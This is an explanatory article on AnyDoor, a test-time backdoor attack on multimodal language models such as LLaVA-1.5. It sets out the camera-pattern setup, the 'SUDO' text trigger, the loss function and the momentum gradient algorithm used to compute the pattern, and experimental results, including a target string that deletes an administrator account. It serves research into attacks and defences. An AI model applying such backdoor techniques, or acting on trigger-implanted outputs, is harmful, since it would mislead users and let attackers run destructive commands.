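# AnyDoor: test-time backdoor attacks on multimodal large language models

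## What a test-time backdoor is

AnyDoor is an attack on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), AI systems that take images as well as text and answer in text. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with the example of a robot. An attacker sticks a printed pattern onto the robot's camera, so that the pattern appears over every picture the camera takes. The robot still gives ordinary answers to questions about what it sees, unless a question contains the word "SUDO". Then it replies with one fixed sentence about wanting to destroy the world, whatever the picture shows and whatever else the question asks. The attacker does not change the model's training data or its weights (the numbers produced by training).

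Lu and colleagues call this a test-time backdoor. In machine learning, "test time" is the period when a trained model is in use. The attack is based on two older ones, the adversarial perturbation and the backdoor.

### Models, questions and perturbations

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe an MLLM as a sequence of three stages. A separate encoder turns each kind of input into vectors (lists of numbers), a fusion step combines the image and text vectors, and a decoder generates the output from the combination. Lu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match pictures with captions, and its decoder is a language model called Vicuna.

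The task in those experiments is visual question answering, which *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed. A system receives an image and a free-form question in ordinary language, and has to answer accurately in ordinary language. The question can concern anything in the picture, including background details. The task is convenient for an attacker because different people may control the image and the question.

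An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed by an attacker to make a model produce an output they want. For an image, it is usually a pattern added to the pixel values. Attackers tend to keep the pattern within a budget so that people will not notice it. Jain and colleagues write the budget as ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation. Under the common choice p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. AnyDoor is a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, in this case a whole sentence, whereas an untargeted attack only pushes it away from the right answer.

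Most early perturbations each worked on only one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single pattern can fool an image classifier on most images. They computed a pattern for each of six classifiers from 10,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255. When they added the patterns to 50,000 other images, the classifiers changed their labels on between 78% and 94% of them. The camera example requires a universal perturbation because the attacker cannot know in advance what the robot will look at. The 2016 patterns only had to change the label to a different one, while AnyDoor's pattern has to make the model output one exact string for any image and question when the trigger is present, and leave its answers unchanged when it is absent.

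That last condition comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present in the input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave what has become the standard example, a road-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but mistakes one with a particular sticker for a speed limit sign. They created the backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding doctored examples to it. The resulting network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean pictures, so a customer who tested it only on those would have had no reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial inputs, which they thought of as "bugs in non-malicious models".

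AnyDoor falls across that line. The model is an honest one, with the weights its developers released, and the attacker exploits its ordinary sensitivity to changes in pixels. Yet the behaviour is conditional, and a person put it there. Write *M*(*V*, *Q*) for the model's answer to image *V* and question *Q*, *A*(*V*) for the image with the pattern added, and *T*(*Q*) for the question with the trigger added. For every image and question, Lu and colleagues want two things to hold:

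*M*(*A*(*V*), *Q*) = *M*(*V*, *Q*)

*M*(*A*(*V*), *T*(*Q*)) = the target string

The first line describes benign behaviour, meaning that the pattern should not change the answer when the trigger is absent. The second line describes the attack. Both are ideals, and the loss function the attacker minimises to find the pattern trades one off against the other.

### Setup and activation

Lu and colleagues compare classic backdoor attacks, adversarial attacks and AnyDoor by when two steps happen: setup, which plants the harmful effect, and activation, which makes it appear. In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker sets up the effect by poisoning the training data, and an input containing the trigger activates it during use, possibly months later. In an adversarial attack, the perturbed image does both, so the model gives the wrong output as soon as it processes the image. In AnyDoor, both steps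 happen during use but at separate times. The attacker puts a pattern on the camera, and the harmful effect appears later, when somebody says the trigger.

The comparison is simplified, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Some classic backdoors have their trigger in the image, or split between the image and the question, and some adversarial attacks perturb the question. Backdoors without poisoned data also existed before 2024. Lu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that altered a model's weights directly, and two 2023 papers on backdooring text-only language models through material in the prompt. Their contribution was to use one modality (the image) to set up the backdoor and another (the text) to activate it, both at test time.

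Attackers still usually plant backdoors by poisoning training data, and they need to poison very little of it. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on two open MLLMs, poisoning about 1% of the fine-tuning data made backdoors with a text trigger succeed more than 90% of the time on most tasks.

Researchers disagree about how to classify AnyDoor's kind of attack. The benchmark excludes backdoor behaviour caused by universal perturbations, on the grounds that it is closer to an adversarial attack and has "a distinct threat model". *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups AnyDoor with a poisoning attack that uses one trigger in the image and one in the text. It classes both as "fused safety risks", attacks whose parts look harmless separately but do damage together.

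A poisoned model carries its backdoor into every copy, and a defender can search for it in the training data or the weights. AnyDoor's backdoor exists only where the pattern is applied, so inspecting the model would reveal nothing, and wiping the camera lens would end the attack. The attacker can also switch to a new trigger or target string by computing another pattern, without retraining the model, but in the camera example someone would have to go back to the robot and replace the old pattern.

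### Why the image carries the setup

Lu and colleagues justify this split between setup and activation with two properties of an input. Capacity is how much an attacker can manipulate the input, and timeliness is how easily the attacker can do so at a chosen moment. Setup needs capacity because one pattern has to hold a conditional rule that works across images and questions, while activation needs timeliness.

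For capacity, AnyDoor relies on *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 separate values, and an attacker can nudge each of them up or down. Text is made of tokens (words and word fragments), and an attacker can only swap a token for another from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the models Fort used. Fort measured the effect of this difference by forcing text-only language models to produce exact continuations, either by replacing input tokens or by altering activations, the vectors into which the model converts the tokens. In a model with 70 million parameters, dictating one output token took about eight replaced tokens but only about 1/24 of a single token's activations, a difference of roughly 190 times. Per bit, the two methods gave similar control (within a factor of two), so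 the advantage of activations seems to come from how many more bits they offer.

This matters for MLLMs because many of them insert the image as vectors among the text vectors, so whoever controls the picture can influence the model's continuous inputs. Fort's numbers apply only loosely to AnyDoor, since Fort altered the vectors directly, in models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, whereas a pattern on an image has to pass through the encoder first. Under Fort's scaling law, a perturbation that has to steer *n* different contexts to *n* different continuations can dictate only 1/*n* as many tokens in each. A pattern that must work on every picture, and preserve a different ordinary answer for each, presumably loses some control over the output in the same way.

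Text suits the trigger because it is easier to time. Giving a robot an instruction with an odd word in it is easier than preparing an image with a trigger patch and getting the robot to photograph it at the right moment. The attacker also needs a chance to stick a pattern on the camera, but can do this at any time before the attack. An adversarial image on its own would need both the capacity to encode the attack and the right timing.

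Li and colleagues list several text-only attacks in which the attacker uses a model's weights to optimise a string that gets past the model's safety training when added to a prompt. But the string has to be in the prompt when the attack happens, so setup and activation again happen at the same time.

### What the attacker needs

To compute the pattern, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's weights, to calculate how a small change in each pixel would change the output. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as LLaVA-1.5. The attacker also needs sample images and questions, but not the correct answers, because the model's own answers to the clean images serve as the reference. The attacker then needs a way to alter every image the model receives, because the backdoor works only on images with the pattern. Someone also has to enter the trigger while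 the pattern is in place. The attacker does not need to access the training data, change the weights or know in advance which images and questions the model will receive.

Outside a computer, the hard part of the attack is altering every image. Lu and colleagues present the camera sticker as a practical way to do this, but they call their demonstrations of it "primarily conceptual at this time". They tested the pattern on image files and video frames, not on a physical camera.

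As a precedent, Lu and colleagues cite *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), for which Li, Schmidt and Kolter printed stickers and fixed them to a real lens. On video from that camera, an image classifier mistook objects for the intended wrong class 52% of the time, averaged over five pairs of classes. This makes it plausible to attack the camera instead of the scene. But a dot on a lens is so far out of focus that it appears in the picture as a faint blur, so the stickers could not produce the fine pixel patterns that most adversarial attacks use. Li, Schmidt and Kolter used at most ten blurred dots, in colours from a list of ten, and designed each sticker to fool the classifier about one class of object. AnyDoor uses fine patterns, and Lu and colleagues offer no evidence that a few blurs could encode a trigger and a whole sentence. An attacker could avoid the optics by altering the images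 in software between the camera and the model, but would already have to have broken into the robot.

Someone has to enter the trigger, and researchers have raised this as a problem with text triggers in general. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, studied backdoors in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They avoided text triggers partly because an attacker can rarely get odd words into another person's prompt unnoticed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, similarly object that end users write the inputs, which rarely contain preset triggers by chance. Both groups plant their backdoors in training and choose triggers that can occur without the attacker's help. An and colleagues use things in the scene, such as an upturned cup or an open drawer,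 while Zhang and colleagues use common words, such as "T-shirt" in a product search.

The objection doesn't apply to the camera example, because there the attacker is a user and can ask a question with "SUDO" in it without tampering with anyone else's prompt. But this limits the attack, since whoever says the trigger must be the attacker or an accomplice and must have access to the robot while the pattern is still on it. A user who provokes an ugly sentence and is the only one to read it also does little harm. The attack becomes serious when, for instance, bystanders hear the robot or other software carries out what the model writes. Some later attacks need no accomplice and are triggered by an innocent user's ordinary question.

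An and colleagues had a second reason for avoiding text triggers, which is a bigger problem for the robot example. In preliminary studies, they found that robot-control models depend mostly on vision and react weakly to subtle changes in wording. Models that answer questions seem to depend more on text. When *BackdoorVLM* trained such models on a text trigger and an image trigger together, they mostly learned to respond to the text and largely ignored the image. Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on question-answering models, where a single word in the prompt has a large effect. A robot whose model outputs movements may be much less responsive to the trigger.

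## How the perturbation is computed

The attacker finds AnyDoor's pattern by optimisation, starting from a blank pattern and adjusting it in small steps. Each step is meant to bring the model closer to giving the target string when the question contains the trigger and its usual answer when it doesn't. The attacker can't optimise for these two conditions directly, because they cover every possible image and question, which is too many to check. An answer also either matches or doesn't, so a pattern that almost works would score the same as a useless one.

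### The loss function

Lu and colleagues therefore use a sample of *K* image-question pairs and replace each condition with a loss, a number that falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. Language models write one token at a time, and the usual loss for an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ is the negative logarithm of its probability:

*L* = −[log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₘ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)]

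Each probability also depends on the image and the question. Lu and colleagues assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Under that assumption, the model is guaranteed to produce the exact string if the loss *L* is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The whole string then has a probability above one half, so each token does too, given the tokens before it, and the model picks it.

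The attacker looks for the pattern *A* that minimises the average, over the *K* pairs, of

*w*₁ · *L*(*M*(*A*(*V*ₖ), *T*(*Q*ₖ)); target string) + *w*₂ · *L*(*M*(*A*(*V*ₖ), *Q*ₖ); *M*(*V*ₖ, *Q*ₖ))

The first term is small when the model outputs the target string for questions with the trigger. The second is small when the model gives its usual answers to questions without the trigger. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set how much each term counts, and both default to 1.

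The second term compares the model only with itself. Correct answers would be a worse reference, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs the model to keep making its usual mistakes, such as taking a wolf for a dog, when the pattern is present. For one of their three test sets, Lu and colleagues generated images with DALL-E, had ChatGPT-4 write questions about them, and used LLaVA-1.5's answers as the reference. They also used LLaVA-1.5's answers to the questions in the other two sets, according to the copy of their documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *AnyDoor*, an entry in an index of open-source software. One of those sets, VQAv2, came with answers written by people, but the attack did not need them. An attacker can thus use any pictures and questions that resemble what the model will receive, and has to collect the clean answers only once because they do not depend on the pattern.

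Without the second term, the loss would reward the target string on questions with the trigger but never penalise it on other questions. The result would probably be an ordinary targeted attack, in which the model outputs the target string whether or not the question contains the trigger. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, give the same reason for a similar term in their own attack.

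Without the first term, a blank pattern would be enough, since it leaves every answer unchanged. The optimisation starts from that blank pattern, so benign behaviour is initially perfect and can only stay the same or get worse as the pattern is optimised. Combining the terms is difficult because the model receives the same perturbed image twice, with two questions that differ only in the trigger. The pattern has to make the model give the target string when the trigger is present and answer normally when it is absent.

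### Where the pattern goes

Lu and colleagues tried three placements for the perturbation. A pixel attack changes the whole image slightly, a corner attack puts a square patch in each corner, and a border attack puts a frame around the edge.

The perturbed area depends on the size of the image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA-1.5 to take images of 336 by 336 pixels (112,896 in total), the highest resolution available in CLIP's image encoders. At that size, a border 6 pixels wide leaves a centre of 324 by 324, so it covers 336² − 324² = 7,920 pixels. Four square patches 32 pixels wide cover 4 × 32² = 4,096 pixels.

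| Placement | Default size | Pixels covered | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Each value changes by at most 32/255 | 112,896 | 100% |
| Corner | Four patches, each 32 pixels wide | 4,096 | 3.6% |
| Border | Frame 6 pixels wide | 7,920 | 7.0% |

With three colour values per pixel, the attacker can adjust 338,688 values in the pixel attack, 23,760 in the border attack and 12,288 in the corner attack. In the pixel attack, each value can change by only about an eighth of its range. For the border and corner attacks, Lu and colleagues restrict only the location of the changes, so the attacker can use strong colours there.

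The pixel attack's limit of 32/255 is loose by the standards of the field. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed 10/255, and Schlarmann and Hein's attack allowed 8/255. People can see noise more easily at the higher limit, and more easily again at 64/255, the highest limit Lu and colleagues tried.

A border is also visible, but it leaves 93% of the picture untouched, including the middle, where the subject of most questions is likely to be. This probably helps the model keep answering normally. The border was the most effective of the three placements overall.

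A border of the same width covers a larger share of a smaller image. Lu and colleagues also attacked InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, which, according to Liu and colleagues, take images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a 6-pixel border covers 10.4% of the image.

### The optimisation, step by step

The basic method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A gradient lists, for every number in the pattern, how quickly the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. The attacker moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. If the resulting pattern exceeds the limits, the attacker replaces it with the nearest pattern within them, a step called projection. In the pixel attack, for example, the attacker resets a value of 35/255 to 32/255.

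Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the starting point hardly mattered. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. But they attacked small image classifiers, one image at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that one run from a blank pattern will find something close to the best pattern for many images and questions at once.

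Lu and colleagues give their algorithm for the border attack. It begins with a blank pattern *A* and a running direction *g* of zero, and each round has five steps:

1. The attacker draws a batch of image-question pairs from the sample.
2. The model processes each perturbed image with the trigger in the question and again without it, which gives the two losses.
3. The attacker adds the losses together, using the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and computes the gradient of the total with respect to the pattern. This calculation runs backwards through the whole model, from the output to the pixels, but the model's weights stay as they are.
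4. The attacker scales the gradient, erases the part that falls outside the border, and adds the rest to 0.9 times the old running direction.
5. The attacker moves every value in the border by a fixed amount *η*, up or down, according to the sign of the running direction.

After 500 rounds the pattern is finished. In symbols, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the total loss, *B* is a mask with 1 for each pixel in the border and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two grids of numbers entry by entry, the last two steps are:

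*g* ← 0.9 · *g* + (∇*L* / ‖∇*L*‖₁) ⊙ *B*

*A* ← *A* − *η* · sign(*g*)

The minus sign in the second line corrects the published algorithm, in which Lu and colleagues add the signed step although they define the attack as minimising the loss. Adding the step would raise the loss, making the target string less likely when the trigger is present and disturbing the ordinary answers when it is absent.

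The plus sign probably comes from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), whose main algorithm has very similar wording. That algorithm is for untargeted attacks, which maximise the loss on the correct label, so adding is correct. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues subtract. AnyDoor is targeted, so it should subtract too, unless *L* is the log-probability of the wanted answers and the attacker maximises it. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula, since patterns computed by increasing the loss would not have produced the target string in the experiments.

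The running direction *g* is the momentum that Dong and colleagues introduced to adversarial attacks. With a factor of 0.9, a gradient from ten rounds ago still counts about 35% as much as the newest one. This steadies the search and helps it get past points where every small change makes things worse but a better solution lies further off. In one of their tests on image classifiers, momentum left the success rate at 100% on the model used to compute the perturbation and raised it from 22.8% to 48.8% on a second model. In AnyDoor, momentum also averages gradients over several batches. This helps because each batch contains only some of the pairs, so a single gradient may favour a few images at the expense of the rest.

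Gradients vary greatly in size from round to round, so the method divides each one by ‖∇*L*‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, to keep a very large gradient from outweighing the others.

The mask keeps the pattern inside the border without a separate projection. Outside the border, *g* starts at zero and nothing is added to it, so its sign is zero and the pattern stays blank. For the corner attack, the attacker would only have to change the mask. The pixel attack needs a mask that covers the whole image, plus a projection that keeps each change within 32/255. The published algorithm also lacks a step to keep the perturbed image's pixel values within the valid range. A working version needs one, because an image file cannot store values outside that range.

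Lu and colleagues also used frequency-domain augmentation, which is not part of their basic algorithm. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* to make perturbations work on models whose weights the attacker does not have. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine detail, and Long and colleagues found that different models are sensitive to different waves. They add random noise to the image, split it into its waves with a discrete cosine transform, multiply the strength of each wave by a random factor, and put the image back together. Computing the gradient on the altered image is a little like computing it on a different model.

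In the AnyDoor experiments, the factors lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and the attacker averages the gradients from 20 altered copies of each image at every step. Over 500 steps, this adds a lot of computation, with 10,000 altered copies for each image used at every step. The attacker already has the model's weights, so does not need help with unfamiliar models. The averaging may still make the pattern less dependent on exact pixel values, but Lu and colleagues did not test the attack with and without it.

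### What is universal and what is not

AnyDoor takes its basic technique from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. When the current pattern doesn't change the classifier's label for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern and shrinks the result to fit the limit. It stops when the pattern changes the label for a chosen share of the sample. This works because any wrong label counts as a success. AnyDoor's conditions are stricter, so Lu and colleagues instead lower an average loss for a fixed number of steps.

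Neither method needs much data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500 images to compute a pattern that changed a classifier's label on more than 30% of new images, even though the classifier had 1,000 possible labels. In most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used 40 or 80 image-question pairs and tested the pattern on 200 others. For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 665,000 examples.

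AnyDoor's pattern is universal over questions as well as images because the sample varies both, but it may not work on every kind of input. For example, if an attacker samples only short questions about street scenes, the pattern may fail on a long question about a chart.

Each pattern is optimised using a loss with a fixed trigger rule *T* and target string, so changing either takes a new optimisation. The attacker can reuse the same images, questions and clean answers, since none of them depend on the trigger. Lu and colleagues present the ease of changing triggers as a problem for defenders, because an attacker whose trigger has become known can quickly switch to another.

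Many patterns may work even for one trigger and one target string. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for the same classifier by shuffling the same sample into different orders. The five looked similar in style but were almost uncorrelated, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1 (identical patterns would score 1). If AnyDoor's patterns vary as much, a defender with a copy of one could not rely on it to recognise the next, even if the attacker keeps the same trigger.

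## Results on LLaVA-1.5 and other models

Lu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They computed each pattern from 40 to 200 image-question pairs and tested it on 200 others.

### Test sets and metrics

The pairs came from three sets. VQAv2, the second version of the visual question answering dataset that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, consists of photographs with questions written by people. SVIT also uses photographs, and its questions need complex reasoning, according to the documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms. For the third set, Lu and colleagues used random captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, as DALL-E prompts for new pictures.

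For questions with the trigger, ExactMatch is the share of answers identical to the target string, and Contain is the share that include it anywhere, even if they continue after it. The two rarely differed by more than one percentage point, so a model that produced the target string nearly always stopped there. The success rates below are ExactMatch scores.

For questions without the trigger, two metrics measure how close the answers to perturbed images stay to the clean ones. The first, BLEU@4, counts shared sequences of one to four words:

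BLEU@4 = 100 · *b* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word sequences in the new answer that also occur in the clean answer, and *b* is a penalty that falls below 1 when the new answer is shorter than the clean one. The second metric, ROUGE-L, is from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), a package for grading summaries. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Identical answers score 100 on both metrics.

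### Success rates on LLaVA-1.5

With 40 pairs for the optimisation and the default size for each placement, the results were:

| Placement | Success, VQAv2 | Success, SVIT | Success, DALL-E | BLEU@4, VQAv2 | BLEU@4, SVIT | BLEU@4, DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 45.1 | 41.4 | 46.6 |
| Pixel | 52.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% | 34.3 | 32.6 | 48.9 |
| Corner | 3.0% | 65.0% | 85.0% | 60.1 | 33.7 | 50.7 |

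The border attack worked best of the three. A border computed from only 40 examples made the model output one exact sentence for about nine in ten new questions with the trigger. The pixel attack did much worse even though it covers the whole image, and doubling its perturbation limit to 64/255 raised its success rate on VQAv2 to only 77.0%.

All three placements did best on the DALL-E pictures, which surprised Lu and colleagues. One possible reason is that ChatGPT-4 wrote all the questions in that set. If its questions resemble one another more than human-written questions do, 40 of them would better represent the other 200.

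Differences of a few points mean little with only 200 test pairs. If a pattern's true success rate is 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 points. For a rate near 50%, it is about 7 points. The border attack's scores on SVIT and DALL-E differ by a single answer, but its lead over the pixel attack is far too large to be due to chance in the selection of test pairs.

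That margin doesn't include chance variation in how the pattern was computed. A different 40 pairs, or the same pairs in different batches, might have produced a pattern that did better or worse. Lu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so their results don't directly show the size of this variation.

The tests of different border sizes suggest that it is considerable. Any pattern that fits in a 6-pixel border also fits in a wider one, so perfect optimisation would do at least as well with the wider border on the examples used to optimise the pattern. But with borders of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 pixels, success on the DALL-E set was 95.5%, 87.0%, 96.5%, 87.0% and 89.0%. The first drop is about three standard errors, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs alone. The wider patterns may have overfitted their 40 examples, or 500 steps may have been too few to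 optimise them well.

The corner attack's 3.0% on VQAv2 may be an accident of this kind. When Lu and colleagues widened the patches from 32 to 40 pixels, success rose to 78.5%. The attack may need patches of some minimum size to work on VQAv2, but 32-pixel patches worked fairly well on the other two datasets, and a single failed run would produce the same pattern.

Larger samples helped in some cases. On VQAv2, the border attack's success rate rose to 98.5% with 160 pairs instead of 40, and was 96.5% with 200. BLEU@4 on that set rose steadily with sample size, from 45.1 to 56.0, so more examples helped with both of the attacker's aims. On the DALL-E set, success reached 100% with 80 and 120 pairs, then fell to 86.5% with 200. The largest drop was on SVIT, where success with an 8-pixel border fell from 95.0% with 40 pairs to 72.5% with 80. More examples should make a pattern generalise better,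 so this drop again suggests that the optimisation is unstable. Because each setting was run only once, a ten-point gap between two settings could easily be due to chance.

Changing the loss weights had no consistent effect. Doubling *w*₁, the weight on the target string, should raise the success rate but make the ordinary answers less like the clean ones. It did so on VQAv2, where success rose to 92.5% and BLEU@4 fell to 33.2, but on the DALL-E set success fell to 85.0% and BLEU@4 rose to 54.6. Doubling *w*₂, the weight on the ordinary answers, should make them more like the clean ones. Lu and colleagues write that it did, but in their results BLEU@4 fell slightly or moderately on all three sets. The most promising variant drew the balance between the two weights at random. It raised success on every set, to 99.5% on SVIT, though BLEU@4 there fell from 41.4 to 38.0.

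### Changes to the ordinary answers

Lu and colleagues conclude that their patterns preserve the model's "benign accuracy", but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the trigger works. A BLEU@4 score between 41 and 47 means the wording of the answers changed noticeably, and neither metric measures whether the new wording is still correct. Suppose, for example, that the clean answer is "The man on the beach is flying a red kite."

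| Answer to the perturbed image | BLEU@4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The person on the beach is flying a red kite. | 78 | 90 |
| The man on the beach is flying a blue kite. | 78 | 90 |
| A red kite is being flown by the man on the beach. | 44 | 45 |

The second answer gets the colour wrong but scores the same as the first, which is correct. The third means the same as the clean answer, yet its BLEU@4 score is about equal to the default border attack's average. An average of 45 could therefore come from harmless rephrasing, many new mistakes, or both.

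Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compared BLEU with human judgement using 284 correlations from 34 papers. Reiter found that BLEU was reasonable for comparing machine translation systems during development, its original purpose. The evidence did not support using it for other kinds of system, for judging individual texts, or as the main test of a scientific hypothesis. The case for using BLEU to evaluate AnyDoor is a little stronger, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed cares whether the answers change, and word overlap measures that fairly directly. But it can't distinguish changes a user would notice from changes they wouldn't.

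ROUGE-L was higher, at 73.1 on VQAv2, 61.3 on SVIT and 76.0 on the DALL-E set. This suggests that many sentences kept their structure while some words changed. But LLaVA-1.5 often starts by repeating the question. Asked what time of day a picture of an airport runway suggests, it answered that "the image suggests" sunrise or sunset "at the airport runway". Most of those words would match the clean answer even if the model had said noon. The words that answer the question make up little of the sentence, so they have little effect on the score.

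Even a border that fails to implant the backdoor changes a good deal of the model's wording. On SVIT and the DALL-E set, Lu and colleagues also computed 6-pixel borders for a difficult target string, and these borders never produced it. With these failed borders, BLEU@4 was 52.2 on SVIT and 57.9 on the DALL-E set, about 11 points higher than with the default attack (41.4 and 46.6). A border of random noise would have been a cleaner comparison, but Lu and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 with and without the pattern, although that dataset includes human answers to check against.

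Lu and colleagues also don't report how often the model outputs the target string without the trigger, though they show one such case among their failures. This rate matters more than rephrasing for a hidden attack, since a system that outputs the target string in reply to ordinary questions will soon be inspected. *BackdoorVLM* reports that for backdoors planted by poisoning, with text triggers, the rate was near 0% without the trigger and nearly 100% with it, on both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The models' ordinary performance hardly changed. An attacker who can poison the training data therefore gets a more dependable backdoor than AnyDoor's default one.

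### Other triggers and target strings

Lu and colleagues then varied the trigger and the target string, using the 6-pixel border throughout. In the lowercase test, they reused the pattern computed for "SUDO" but typed "sudo". The other rows use patterns computed for the new trigger or target.

| Variation | VQAv2 | SVIT | DALL-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 89.5% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Lowercase trigger | 59.5% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
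| Trigger made of punctuation marks | 70.5% | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| Longer trigger, "TTBA start!" | 95.0% | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Trigger at a random place in the question | 86.5% | 73.5% | 92.0% |
| Three-word target string | 90.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Ten random trigger-target pairs, average | 65.1% | 89.3% | 90.6% |
| Function call as target string | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The lowercase result shows that the backdoor doesn't require the exact trigger. This helps an attacker who speaks the trigger aloud, because speech recognition may transcribe it in uppercase or lowercase. It also makes accidental activation more likely, because the model may respond to similar words. Lu and colleagues did not replace the trigger with unrelated words, so their tests don't show how much a word can differ from "SUDO" and still activate the backdoor.

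The AnyDoor paper states that clear extensions of the trigger improve the attack. "TTBA start!" did better than "SUDO" on VQAv2 but worse on the other two datasets, and each difference was about as large as chance could explain. The garbled trigger did clearly worse on VQAv2 and the DALL-E dataset.

Placing the trigger at random made the model's answers to questions without the trigger much worse, which the attack's success rates don't measure. BLEU@4 fell from 45.1 to 33.8 on VQAv2, from 41.4 to 7.8 on SVIT and from 46.6 to 16.8 on the DALL-E set. At 7.8, very little of the original wording is left, so a user of the SVIT version would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. The published scores don't show whether the model was giving the target string to many of these questions or answering them in some other unusual way. Lu and colleagues say that random placement does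 not reduce the attack's effectiveness, which is roughly true of success rates on VQAv2 and the DALL-E set, but not on SVIT.

In the camera example, the attacker can avoid this problem by always saying the trigger first. Random placement would matter more if the trigger had to work inside text written by someone else.

Lu and colleagues drew the random pairs from a list of triggers, mostly nonsense strings, and a list of targets, which were abusive sentences and fragments of code. The average on VQAv2 was only 65.1%, well below the default pair's 89.5%, so the default result partly reflects a favourable choice of words. The results on the other sets were more impressive, with averages near 90%. On the DALL-E set, the ten pairs averaged 90.6%, so every pair must have worked at least some of the time, because one complete failure would have limited the average to 90%.

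### The function-call target

Most of the target strings are only unpleasant to read, but one is a function call that would delete an administrator's account. A function call is structured text that an AI agent writes to make other software do something. The attack with this target succeeded on fewer than half the questions in VQAv2 and on none in the other two sets (last row of the table).

Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to their 500 optimisation steps, which they consider too few for such a target. They suggest running more but do not report trying it. The explanation is plausible because greedy decoding has to choose every bracket, quotation mark and name correctly, and a model would hardly ever write such things when answering a question about a picture. The failed patterns also left the ordinary answers closer to the clean ones than the default patterns did, as one would expect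 if the optimisation had made little progress on the target string.

A border may also be unable to encode such a long and unlikely string for every image and question, however many steps the attacker takes. This would be consistent with Fort's scaling law, which limits how many tokens an input can dictate across many contexts. Code itself does not seem to be the obstacle, since about half of the targets listed for the random pairs are short code fragments, and every pair drawn from that list had some success on the DALL-E set. Running the attack for more steps on the same function call would help distinguish the two explanations.

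An attack on an agent that uses tools has to produce its target output more exactly than an attack on a chatbot. A threatening sentence with one wrong word is still threatening, but software will usually reject a command with a missing bracket. So the attack as published would have done nothing to such an agent on the SVIT and DALL-E sets. The 46.5% on VQAv2 is more worrying, because the attacker can ask repeatedly and needs the command to go through only once. If attempts were independent, five questions would give about a 96% chance of at least one success. Some images probably resist the attack every time, so the real figure would be lower.

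Lu and colleagues measured whether LLaVA-1.5 wrote the command, which is the first step of such an attack. The model was not connected to any software. An agent would also have to recognise the text as a valid call to one of its tools and have permission to delete the account.

### Larger and different models

Lu and colleagues also attacked the version of LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, and describe it as more robust than the smaller one. They compared the two on VQAv2:

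| Placement | Success, 7B | Success, 13B | BLEU@4, 7B | BLEU@4, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, limit 48/255 | 56.5% | 45.0% | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| Corner, 48-pixel patches | 87.5% | 86.5% | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Border, 6 pixels | 89.5% | 89.5% | 45.1 | 36.0 |

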